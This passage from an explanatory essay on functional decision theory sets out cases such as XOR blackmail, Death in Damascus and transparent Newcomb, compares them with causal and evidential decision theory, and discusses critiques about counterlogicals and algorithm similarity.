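A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also cooperates with her twin, but EDT and FDT lead to different choices in a case from Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2015). An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. A predictor who is honest, greedy and, for simplicity, infallible finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of two things is true (a condition logicians call "XOR"): the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will refuse. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

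The possibilities are:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays if she gets the letter | No letter; loses 1,000,000 | Letter; loses 1,000 |
| She refuses if she gets the letter | Letter; loses 1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Her expected losses are:

Pay: 1,000,000t + 1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuse: 1,000,000t

If the probability of termites, t, is 0.1, someone who pays loses 100,900 on average and someone who refuses loses 100,000. The agent's choice affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites, so a functional theorist refuses. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the difference as 1,000 for every t, because its formula includes the payment whether or not she has termites. But an agent who would pay never gets the letter when she has termites, so the difference is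 1,000 × (1 − t). Refusing is still better unless she was already certain of termites.

An evidential theorist conditions on having received the letter. She concludes that if she pays, her house has no termites and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. She pays, so a predictor who knows how she reasons can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is free of termites.

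Causal and functional theorists both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter, refused to pay, and has termites. The causal theorist thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, but would have 1,000 dollars less, which would mean that the infallible predictor had been wrong. The functional theorist thinks that if she had paid, she would never have received the letter.

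### Death in Damascus

In the next case, which Gibbard and Harper made famous in decision theory, a causal decision theorist has trouble reaching any decision. The numbers here are from Soares and Levinstein. Death meets a woman in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay 1 dollar to flee to Aleppo. She dies if Death is in the same city and otherwise survives, which she values at 1,000 dollars. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and he cannot change it. His predictions are perfect.

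Suppose she follows CDT and is sure she will stay. Then she is sure Death will be in Damascus. Her choice has no effect on where he goes, so she calculates that fleeing is worth 999 and staying 0. But once she is sure she will flee, she is sure Death will be in Aleppo, and now staying is worth 1,000 and fleeing −1. She therefore has a reason to change her mind whichever option she settles on.

The philosopher James Joyce holds that she must keep deliberating. Let p be her credence that she will stay, which is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − p), and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1. If p is 0.9, staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899. This makes her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo, so she has to recalculate. If she adjusts her credences gradually, she ends up at p = 0.5005, where the two options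 are worth the same. Joyce holds that she may then do either. Another causal theorist, Frank Arntzenius, holds that the theory determines what she should believe about her choice but not which option she should choose.

At that point each option looks worth 499.50 to her, as though she had about an even chance of surviving. Yet she knows she will die wherever she goes, and if she flees, she also loses a dollar.

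A functional theorist's calculation is simpler. Death's location depends on her decision function. If its output is "stay", he will be in Damascus and she gets 0. If its output is "flee", he will be in Aleppo and she gets −1, so she stays. Yudkowsky and Soares use larger sums in the same ratio, 1,000,000 for her life and 1,000 for the journey, so the causal theorist's equilibrium is the same.

A variant by Arif Ahmed makes the problem for CDT worse. Fleeing is now free, and for 1 dollar the woman can buy a random coin that Death can't predict. Letting it choose her city gives her a 50 per cent chance of survival. A functional theorist values the coin at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 and each city chosen without it at 0, so she buys it. A causal theorist also values the coin at 499, but whatever her credences about where Death will be, she values at least one city at 500 or more. She therefore doesn't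 buy the coin, and she dies because Death has predicted her choice.

In the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a note allows that some form of CDT other than Joyce's or Arntzenius's might recommend the coin. The paper therefore adds a case, Death on Olympus, that is meant to count against every standard form. The woman can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay 1,001 dollars to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

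| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent does better in either city than on the mountain. A causal theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so she doesn't climb, and she dies with a payoff of 0. A functional theorist compares only the three cases in which Death is where she is. Each city is then worth 0 and the mountain 500, so she climbs. An evidential theorist also climbs.

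### Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent stranded in the desert gets a ride to the city and must then decide whether to pay the driver. Causal and evidential theorists give the same answer, and functional theorists disagree with both. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants 1,000 dollars on arrival and detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

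A causal theorist sees that paying will cost 1,000 and bring her nothing. An evidential theorist already knows that she is safe, so learning that she has paid would only be bad news. Neither would pay. Each can foresee this in the desert and so cannot honestly promise the money, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent. The first holds 1,000 dollars, and the predictor has put 1,000,000 dollars in the second only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. For an agent who sees the million and conditions on it, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 dollars and taking only the second is worth 1,000,000, so agents who follow CDT or EDT take both. The predictor expects this, so such agents seldom find the second box full.

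A functional theorist instead sets her function's response to a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw the second one empty. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, her two options are worth:

Take one box when it is full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

Take both when it is full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

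If she would sensibly take both boxes on seeing an empty one, q is 1, and the values are 990,010 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. She therefore takes one box, leaving behind 1,000 dollars that she can see and could take.

To reach this answer, she has to evaluate a rule, "when I see a full box, I take only that one", and count how the rule affects her chances of ever seeing a full box. If she evaluated only the act, she would treat the full box as a given that neither act can change, and she would take both boxes for the extra thousand. The same reasoning applies in the city. If the driver judges payers and non-payers equally well, a rule of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990, and a rule of not paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, so she pays.

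Many people think that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since one story makes the thousand dollars vivid and the other makes dying in the desert vivid. They also suggest that failing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They give two further reasons for taking one box. First, causal and evidential theorists would both bind themselves in advance to take one box if they had notice, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent should be able to do the same thing without being bound. Second, an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the contents, even though accurate information should not make a rational agent worse off.

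By the same reasoning, a functional theorist must refuse some blackmailers even when their threats are already under way. Suppose a blackmailer predicts that an agent will pay, and so starts a program that will publish the agent's secret unless she sends 1,000. Publication would cost her 1,000,000. An agent who would pay can expect to be targeted and lose 1,000. An agent who would refuse is targeted only if the blackmailer misjudges her. If this happens with probability 0.0009, refusing costs 900 on average, so she refuses, even after she has received the threat and the program is running. If the probability were above 0.001, she would pay.

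### Single outputs and whole policies

A policy assigns an act to every situation the agent might find herself in. Yudkowsky and Soares's printed formula doesn't choose a whole policy. It chooses one entry, the output for the observation the agent has made, and leaves her response to other observations as something she may be uncertain about. They prefer a version in which she selects the whole policy and then looks up what it prescribes. With π for a policy, she finds the π that maximises

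E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

and then performs π(x), the act that π assigns to her observation x.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma and Death in Damascus, there is only one situation to plan for, so a policy is a single output. In XOR blackmail, the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes, the agent must evaluate her response without first conditioning on what she has seen, but the single-output version already does this. In the transparent case, taking one box when it is full is better for every value of q between 0 and 1. The best response to a full box does not depend on her response to an empty one, so she can choose them separately.

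An agent using functional decision theory needs to choose a whole policy, rather than a single action, when the best response to one observation depends on its response to another. In a problem from Wei Dai, for example, two copies of an agent must press different buttons. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to press either button, both might choose "left" and lose. If they compare whole policies instead, they need only a shared rule for breaking ties to settle on the same winning policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they can tell, the policy and action versions of the theory differ only in problems with several agents.

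### Too many correlations, or too few

Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT and CDT both go wrong in how an agent imagines acting differently. They say an EDT agent keeps every correlation between her act and the world, even a spurious one. They illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then needs a medical check-up that costs $1,000. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

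An evidential theorist can reply that the trouble comes from her belief about what she will do. If she had expected to take the 100, taking the 1 would have been the sign of a cosmic ray, and she would have taken the 100. But in giving this reply, she concedes that her theory can recommend either choice, depending on what she already expects to do.

A defender of EDT has a better answer in cases about lesions and genes. The tickle defence applies to the best-known version, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that the problem is unfair to EDT, because if everyone like the agent followed EDT, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers drop the case.

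Functional theorists rely on XOR blackmail instead, because an agent who follows EDT still pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge. Richard Jeffrey's ratification test, which rules out acts that an agent would no longer prefer once she was sure of doing them, doesn't help either. An evidential theorist can still defend paying on the grounds that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose 1,000 and those who refuse lose 1,000,000. Before the letter came, the evidential theorist would also have preferred to be someone who refuses. She and the functional theorist disagree about whether to keep acting on that preference once the letter has arrived.

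Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to CDT that Yudkowsky earlier made to Bob, the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, who imagines his act changing while the procedure that produces it stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336.

In reply, causal theorists can point out that a deterministic agent can never act differently from how she does, so everyone who deliberates has to imagine something that will not happen. But a different bodily movement is at least logically possible, while a different output from the same function is not. Causal theorists also appeal to dominance in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument assumes we should hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. If we instead hold fixed the dependence between act and prediction, taking one box does better,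 so each theory has its own notion of dominance, and none is neutral.

Gibbard and Harper accept the instability in Death in Damascus. They think that whichever city the woman chooses, she would have lived if she had chosen the other, and that any reason to expect one choice is a reason to make the other. Joyce and Simon Burgess also accept that a causal theorist should want to follow a different theory in future problems while keeping CDT for a problem already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a defect in a theory of rationality, but it is consistent.

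*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the two camps are working on different problems. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's view that much of their disagreement concerns what decision theory is for. This fits the hitchhiker case well, since a causal theorist in the city asks what is best to do now, while a functional theorist asks which response to being in the city is best to have.

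Yudkowsky and Soares admit that followers of both theories imagine impossible things. A causal theorist imagines reliable predictions failing, and a functional theorist looking at a full box imagines that it would probably have been empty if they took both boxes. They say the only difference is that the functional theorist ends up richer. Their diagnosis therefore can't show by itself that FDT is correct, so their case depends on how well its followers do.

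### From TDT to the journal article

The main difference between FDT and TDT is that agents following FDT don't condition on their observations. In counterfactual mugging, the FDT formula therefore recommends paying, as updateless decision theory does. According to *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a version of TDT that updates should be judged on problems where the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs she actually receives, while an updateless theory can also be judged on problems where the payoff depends on what she would do given other inputs.

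The two theories also represent genes and lesions differently. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, the gene affects the initial state of the agent's computation. In FDT, the agent's output is the value of a mathematical function, and a lesion can't change that value, just as it can't change the sum of two numbers. It can only affect which function the agent runs. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent one function if she likes smoking and another if she doesn't, and she can't tell which she is running. The function for people who like smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion. If she has the lesion with probability p and smoking is worth 1,000 to her, the output "smoke" raises her expected utility by 1,000p and doesn't change her chance of cancer.

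The journal article concentrates on cases with less disputed answers. It leaves out the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes and doesn't treat Newcomb's problem as decisive, because intuitions about it are so divided. Its formula is a sum over states, like those for CDT and EDT, and a note extends it to an agent who is uncertain which graph is right:

EU(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) × P(s | doᵢ(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

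Here Gᵢ is one of the possible graphs, and doᵢ is the intervention on that graph. The agent calculates the expected utility of a for each graph, then averages the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each graph is. According to another note, FDT is a theory of which act to perform, not of which algorithm to have, even though the agent evaluates her acts by imagining different outputs of her algorithm.

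*Cheating Death in Damascus* also applies FDT to two cases in which the right graph is less obvious. One is Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, in which an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. She is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. The article treats being a psychopath as a disposition to act in certain ways, which depends on the agent's decision function. If she pressed the button, she would be a psychopath and would die, so she doesn't press it.

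In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent can shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. In the article's model, the lesion sometimes bypasses the agent's reasoning and controls her act. When her FDT reasoning controls the act, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she shoots, even though people who shoot do worse on average than people who don't.

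According to the article, one could also model the psychopath in this second way, with psychopathy bypassing the agent's reasoning. She should then press the button if she was unlikely enough to be a psychopath to begin with. The answer therefore depends on which graph is used, and the story doesn't specify one.

The article is also more explicit than the 2017 paper about what FDT lacks. Besides an account of counterlogicals, it needs an account of similarity between algorithms, because a predictor or a twin will usually run only an approximation of the agent's procedure.

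## When do two agents run the same decision procedure?

The two accounts that FDT lacks, of counterlogicals and of similarity between algorithms, both matter to Greene and Levinstein's version of the formula in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(MyAlg(input) = a □→ s) × u(a, s)

MyAlg is the agent's decision procedure, and its input is a description of her problem, including what she believes and wants. To evaluate an act, she supposes that MyAlg returns that act for this input. For every act except the one MyAlg actually returns, this supposition is a counterlogical, meaning that it is logically impossible. She must then judge which other choices and predictions would be different if the supposition were true.

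### Impossible suppositions

On the standard account of "would", which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, "if A were true, C would be true" holds if C is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. When A is logically impossible, there are no such worlds, and Lewis counts the sentence as true whatever C is. Both "If 7 were even, Paris would be in France" and "If 7 were even, Paris would be in Japan" are therefore true on his account.

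An agent who put this "would" into the FDT formula would get absurd results. Suppose Aomame and her twin compute the same function. Whichever action it returns, the formula gives the other action a higher value. If the function in fact returns "cooperate", cooperating is worth 5 dollars. But on the standard account, it is true both that her twin would cooperate if the function returned "defect" and that her twin would defect if it did. Each state gets a weight of 1, so defecting is worth 1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 11 dollars, which is more than the game can pay. If the function in fact returns "defect", defecting is worth 1 dollar and cooperating is worth 1 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 5 dollars.

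Barnett reaches a similar result through proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares give no strict definition of subjunctive dependence, so Barnett suggests one. Under part of this definition, B depends on A if A states what an agent's function returns and B follows logically from A. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. So from the false supposition that her function returns the worse of two acts, an agent could derive an excellent outcome and conclude that she should choose that act. Researchers who study agents that choose by searching for proofs call a version of this the "5 and 10 problem".

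A functional theorist can reply that the agent doesn't derive consequences this way. The agent only follows the arrows in its graph, and no arrow leads from its decision to the location of Paris. This blocks the derivation, but it depends on the graph having the right arrows. Barnett asks what the agent is entitled to hold fixed after supposing a contradiction, and drawing a graph assumes an answer without justifying it.

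Greene and Levinstein make the more general point, in defence of FDT, that causal theorists also need impossible suppositions of a kind, namely small "miracles" that break the laws of nature. They think the important question is which kind of supposition is relevant to evaluating decisions, not which is more "real".

This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects FDT simply because its followers imagine the impossible, but it doesn't solve Barnett's problem. The standard account can distinguish true claims about small miracles from false ones because some possible worlds contain small miracles, but it can't do this for counterlogicals.

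### What a better account would need

A workable account has to make some counterlogicals true and others false, and give the agent weights that obey the laws of probability, unlike the weights behind the 11 dollars. It should also imply that when she supposes a different output, her twin's choice changes, but the termites in her house and the multiplication table stay the same.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that the nearest impossible world would be useful to an agent following the theory. He takes Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so such a world might contain no atoms and nothing of value. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine an ordinary world with one different output, but MacAskill objects that they haven't explained how she could do so.

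Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. According to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, one of his worries is that supposing a contradiction leads to inconsistent probabilities. An agent who supposes "A and not-A" should give it a probability of 1. She must then give A a probability of 1 and not-A a probability of 1, although the two are meant to add up to 1.

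Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this problem can be solved by separating the agent's use of "not" from the theorist's. A theorist describing someone who rejects classical logic can report that she is certain of a sentence of the form "A and not-A" in her own language. In his own language, he still gives zero credence to "she accepts this sentence and it is not the case that she accepts it". The laws of probability apply to the theorist's "not", so the agent's strange suppositions don't break them.

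Philosophers have proposed several ways to give counterlogicals content:

- Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank all of them by similarity to ours.
- Others extend causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts, as functional theorists do.
- Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat a counterlogical as a temporary change in what words mean. To ask what would follow if a function returned "defect", one looks for a reading of the words on which it does, and checks what else comes out true on that reading.

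The last approach needs no impossible worlds. It also suggests how people know such things, since they can reason about other interpretations of their words. But a great many interpretations are possible, and Kocurek acknowledges that a complete theory would have to say which are reasonable. For Aomame, a reasonable interpretation has to change her twin's output along with her own. The theory of meaning doesn't supply that restriction, so she would still need to know which procedures' outputs change together.

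### Which function, or whichever function

Kocurek also argues that most agents can do without counterlogicals. "My decision procedure" can mean the particular function an agent runs (the *de re* reading) or whichever function she would be running (the *de dicto* reading). The function she runs could not have returned anything else, but she could have been running a different function, so she supposes nothing impossible if she means the phrase *de dicto*. Similarly, there are eight planets, and although eight could not have been seven, there could have been seven planets.

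On the *de dicto* reading, an agent still takes one box, smokes in the smoking lesion problem and stays in Damascus. The reading also suits people, who seldom know what function they run. The impossible supposition matters only to an agent who is certain she would be running the same function whatever her procedure returned, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might meet this condition, and so might a philosopher convinced enough of FDT to be sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. The problem therefore remains for the artificial agents that FDT's developers had in mind.

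Barnett prefers the *de dicto* reading too, but Yudkowsky and Soares rejected something close to it because the predictor has predicted the function the agent actually uses. Whether their objection succeeds depends on how the predictor made the prediction. A predictor who examined the agent yesterday would have found a different function if she had been running one then, and would have predicted accordingly.

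The twin case is harder because if Aomame had been running a different function, her twin in the next room might still have been running the old one. Barnett therefore has the agent hold fixed that she and her twin run the same function, whichever it is. This assumption is reasonable for two people with the same upbringing, but much less so for two calculators that humans and aliens built independently. If the humans had built theirs to add instead of multiply, the aliens' calculator would still have multiplied. On the *de re* reading, the two displays do vary together, so a functional theorist who gives up that reading loses some of the dependences that set her theory apart.

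### Does a physical process compute one function?

So far the argument has assumed that there is a fact about which function an agent runs. MacAskill denies this. His argument goes as follows:

1. Under FDT, what an agent should do depends on whether other processes, such as a predictor's simulation, run her algorithm.
2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs.
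3. Nothing in the process itself makes one interpretation correct.
4. So there is no fact about whether the predictor runs her algorithm. On one interpretation she should take one box, and on another she should take both.

MacAskill supports the second and third premises with two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country. They are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so it displays "–4" for 2 + 2. Perhaps it works out the sum and then reverses the sign, in which case it runs a different algorithm. Or perhaps people in that country use "–" to mark positive numbers, and it runs the same algorithm with different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about which description is right.

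He admits that philosophers have tried to say when a physical process carries out a computation. But most of their accounts rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are usually many such mappings, so on those accounts a process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's decision procedure, supposing that the procedure had a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. This could change the value of the agent's options for reasons that have nothing to do with her choice.

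The calculators are a weak example, because the notation makes no difference to the dependence. If the sum of 2 and 2 were different, both displays would be different, whatever "–" means abroad. Anyone who can see one display can work out the other. Both displays subjunctively depend on the sum in Yudkowsky and Soares's wider sense of the term, so the first premise is stricter than FDT requires. Similarly, an agent can expect her twin's choice to follow her own even if the twin's program is written in a different language, as long as it does the same thing.

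A later proposal builds a version of FDT on this idea. It replaces "the same algorithm" with an isomorphism, a translation under which two processes behave alike. Let f be the agent's function and g the function that describes the other process. They are isomorphic if there is a reversible translation φ of inputs and a reversible translation ψ of outputs such that, for every input x,

g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x))

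For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and ψ reverses the sign. The translation can also be partial. Aomame only needs it to cover cooperating and defecting in this game, not everything she and her twin might think or do.

Under this proposal, an agent first works out what she would do as a causal theorist. She then looks for isomorphisms she can check and benefit from, and estimates how likely each is to hold. She assumes that the other process will respond to her output according to the translation if the isomorphism holds, and that the world will behave as a causal theorist would expect if it doesn't. She departs from CDT only if doing so has a higher expected utility. She can check for isomorphisms by ordinary means, such as comparing source code, feeding two programs many inputs in search of a disagreement, or testing a predictor's record in randomised trials. She can ignore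 the US economy, since nobody has found a usable translation between it and anyone's decisions.

This answers the worry about notation, but an isomorphism alone doesn't distinguish similarity from correlation. If everyone who has a lesion smokes and nobody else does, there is a perfect translation between "smokes" and "has the lesion". The agent is supposed to reject this translation because changing her decision would not change the lesion, but the translation was meant to establish what depends on her decision in the first place.

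A functional theorist could also accept that the answer is partly up to the agent. Agents already differ in their credences, and the theorist could treat an agent's graph the same way, as part of her outlook rather than a description of some further fact. Greene and Levinstein lean this way. They don't assume one correct measure of likeness, and they let a theorist choose one partly by the verdicts she wants. MacAskill's argument has much less force if FDT's advice to an agent is relative to her graph. But if any graph is acceptable, an agent can justify almost any choice, so the theorist still needs some standard for which graphs are reasonable.

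### Opponents who are only partly alike

Agents are rarely exact copies of each other. Greene and Levinstein illustrate partial similarity with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between Aomame, who follows FDT, and Randolf, who follows either FDT or CDT at random. Randolf defects if he follows CDT but may cooperate if he follows FDT. From Aomame's perspective, her cooperating makes his cooperation more likely but not certain. Greene and Levinstein don't assign specific numbers, and they conclude that her choice depends on the payoffs and on how likely he is to use FDT.

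The arithmetic is simple with the payoffs from the twin case. Let r be the probability that Randolf follows FDT, and assume that when he does, his output matches hers. If Aomame cooperates, she gets 5 dollars when he follows FDT and nothing when he follows CDT. If she defects, he defects either way and she gets 1 dollar. So:

Cooperate: r × 5 + (1 − r) × 0 = 5r

Defect: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1 = 1

She cooperates if r is above 0.2. With an imperfect twin, she needed to be more than 71 per cent confident that they would choose alike. The threshold is lower against Randolf because he defects whenever she does, so she can never exploit him. An imperfect twin might cooperate when she defects, in which case she wins 10 dollars.

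Now suppose that when Randolf follows FDT, he matches her choice with probability m and otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 5rm, and defecting is worth 1 + 9r(1 − m). She should cooperate if m is above 5/7 and r is greater than 1/(14m − 9), which is about 0.28 when m is 0.9 and about 0.45 when m is 0.8. If m is below 5/7, she should defect even if he is certain to follow FDT.

The probabilities r and m are of different kinds. Aomame can estimate r from evidence about Randolf, such as how often he has used each theory. But m is the probability that his output would match hers if hers were different, and for one of her two options that supposition is a counterlogical. Even if both of them follow FDT, their procedures may receive different inputs, because she is facing someone who may be a causal theorist, while he may know that he is facing a functional theorist. Greene and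 Levinstein acknowledge that the links between algorithms are hard to identify and that nobody has settled the technical details.

### From simulations to statistical signs

Similarity also matters in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor can be accurate without using anything like the agent's algorithm. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. In others, he knows what she did last time, or he has painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will find it hard to leave behind. Even weak indicators like these are enough for a Newcomb problem. MacAskill thinks that on the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should treat such links as mere statistical correlations and take both boxes. FDT would then recommend one-boxing in only a small share of Newcomb problems, although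 one-boxing was a large part of its appeal.

The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts this result for the predictor who looks at eye colour. The position is consistent, but it limits the usual argument for taking one box, which is that one-boxers get rich. One-boxers also get rich when the predictor goes by nationality, so a functional theorist can't rely on that argument alone. She has to add that the million must depend on what the agent's procedure returns.

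MacAskill next objects that there is no sharp line between a prediction and a statistical sign. Suppose a physical condition S makes people likely to take one box and also mechanically causes money to be put in the opaque box. A follower of FDT should take both boxes. Now suppose the money is there because a person looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and therefore fills the box. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now want to take one box. He then imagines a series of cases in between, in which the person understands less and less of what he is doing, and a second series in which S itself gradually becomes more like an agent making predictions. Somewhere in each series, a tiny change would switch the right choice under FDT between two boxes and one, which he finds very implausible.

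A functional theorist needn't accept his description of the first series. If the person fills the box whenever he sees S, he is just another part of the mechanism, and she should still take both boxes. She has a reason to take just one box only if he works out what her procedure will return, and would have reached a different conclusion if it returned something else.

That still leaves a range of cases, since he might work it out more or less faithfully. Let d be the probability that the prediction would follow her output, and suppose that otherwise some fixed sign determines it and fills the box with probability g. Then:

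One box: 1,000,000 × (d + (1 − d)g)

Both boxes: 1,000,000 × (1 − d)g + 1,000

One-boxing is better by 1,000,000d − 1,000, so she should take one box if d is above 0.001. Her choice switches at that point, but the two options are worth the same there, so a tiny change in the predictor changes the difference in their value only slightly. Every theory based on expected utility has such switches. For example, an evidential theorist changes her choice when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent, and nobody takes this to refute her theory.

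This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. If a predictor either runs her algorithm or doesn't, then one small physical change can move d from 0 to 1 and the advantage of one-boxing from −1,000 to 999,000. Uncertainty about which kind of predictor she faces would smooth out the jump, but MacAskill can describe a predictor whose workings she knows completely. She then needs a measure of how far the prediction depends on her output, and functional theorists have not provided one.

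Under the version of FDT that relies on isomorphisms, an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. She takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person with good instincts. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her, unless she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation. In that case, she takes one box inside it and both boxes outside it. Defenders of this version don't regard these differences as a fault, because what she can gain from the link between her choice and the prediction changes from case to case.

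### Decision rules as nodes in a graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines an agent's predisposition more precisely, using a causal graph with two layers. The lower layer contains ordinary variables, such as the agent's act, the prediction and her payoff. Each of these variables has a parent in the upper layer, called its mechanism, which determines how it responds to the other lower-layer variables. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule. If she has only one decision to make, this rule is also her policy.

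In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to her act, and another runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. The correlation between act and prediction therefore comes from the rule. An agent who follows FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both her act and the prediction. Similarly, in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she sets a whole policy.

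The two layers also help make some problems coherent. In one version of the transparent-box problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent will take it alone. He could not be reliable if the agent takes only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, because she would prove him wrong every time. His prediction depends on her act, which depends on what he has put in the box, so the graph contains a loop. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on her rule. The predictor then predicts what she would do if she saw a full box, and he can be right about that even if the box is empty.

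Aomame's source code, so to speak, is a common cause of her policy and her twin's. If she intervenes physically on her own policy, she changes what the code has produced in her but doesn't affect her twin. For her twin's policy to change too, she has to suppose that the code works differently wherever anyone runs it. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that represents this supposition a logical-causal model, and in it an arrow runs from her policy to her twin's.

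They therefore describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on what she has observed, and she uses logical causation in place of physical causation. Since one can make either change without the other, they compare six theories. "Updateful" theories condition on observations and "updateless" ones do not:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
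|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

A follower of updateless CDT takes one box in both box problems, although she uses only physical causation. She disagrees with the functional theorist about the twins. On this picture, one-boxing is therefore rational without counterlogicals, provided that the predictor responds to her policy. She needs counterlogicals to justify cooperating when her policy does not physically affect the other agent's.

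### Learning what depends on what

A causal theorist can, in principle, find out what she needs to know by experiment. She finds agents like herself who face the same problem, assigns them acts at random, and records what happens. The assignment has to come from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen it. For updateless CDT, she assigns decision rules instead of acts. An evidential theorist doesn't need an experiment, since she can observe what similar agents do and how they fare.

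FDT has no comparable method. To test a logical intervention, someone would have to make the same source code produce a different policy everywhere at once. People can often imagine the result, but MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how a follower of FDT could discover it from observation and experiment, "even in principle". The follower would need a formal theory of logical causation. An experimenter could give both members of many pairs the same randomly chosen program and find that cooperative pairs earn more, but he would be physically changing which program they run. Causal and functional theorists dispute whether Aomame may reason as though she were making that change for both agents.

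Kocurek suggests that perhaps no single graph or ranking of impossible worlds suits every case. Artificial agents might use machine learning to find the graphs or rankings that bring the most utility in typical situations. This could work well enough in practice, although Kocurek would still prefer an explanation of how an agent should assess impossible suppositions.

MacDermott and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with updateless EDT. An agent who follows it conditions on her decision rule instead of intervening on it, as FDT requires, so she needs only observational data. They think the two theories disagree only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Barnett would object that the agent gives up smoking because people whose policy is to smoke tend to have the lesion,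 which is the mistake FDT was designed to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares have less basis for this objection, since they recommend dropping that case.

The substitute still requires a judgement about likeness. To learn how people fare under different decision rules, an agent has to observe people who follow different rules but are otherwise like her, and decide which similarities matter.

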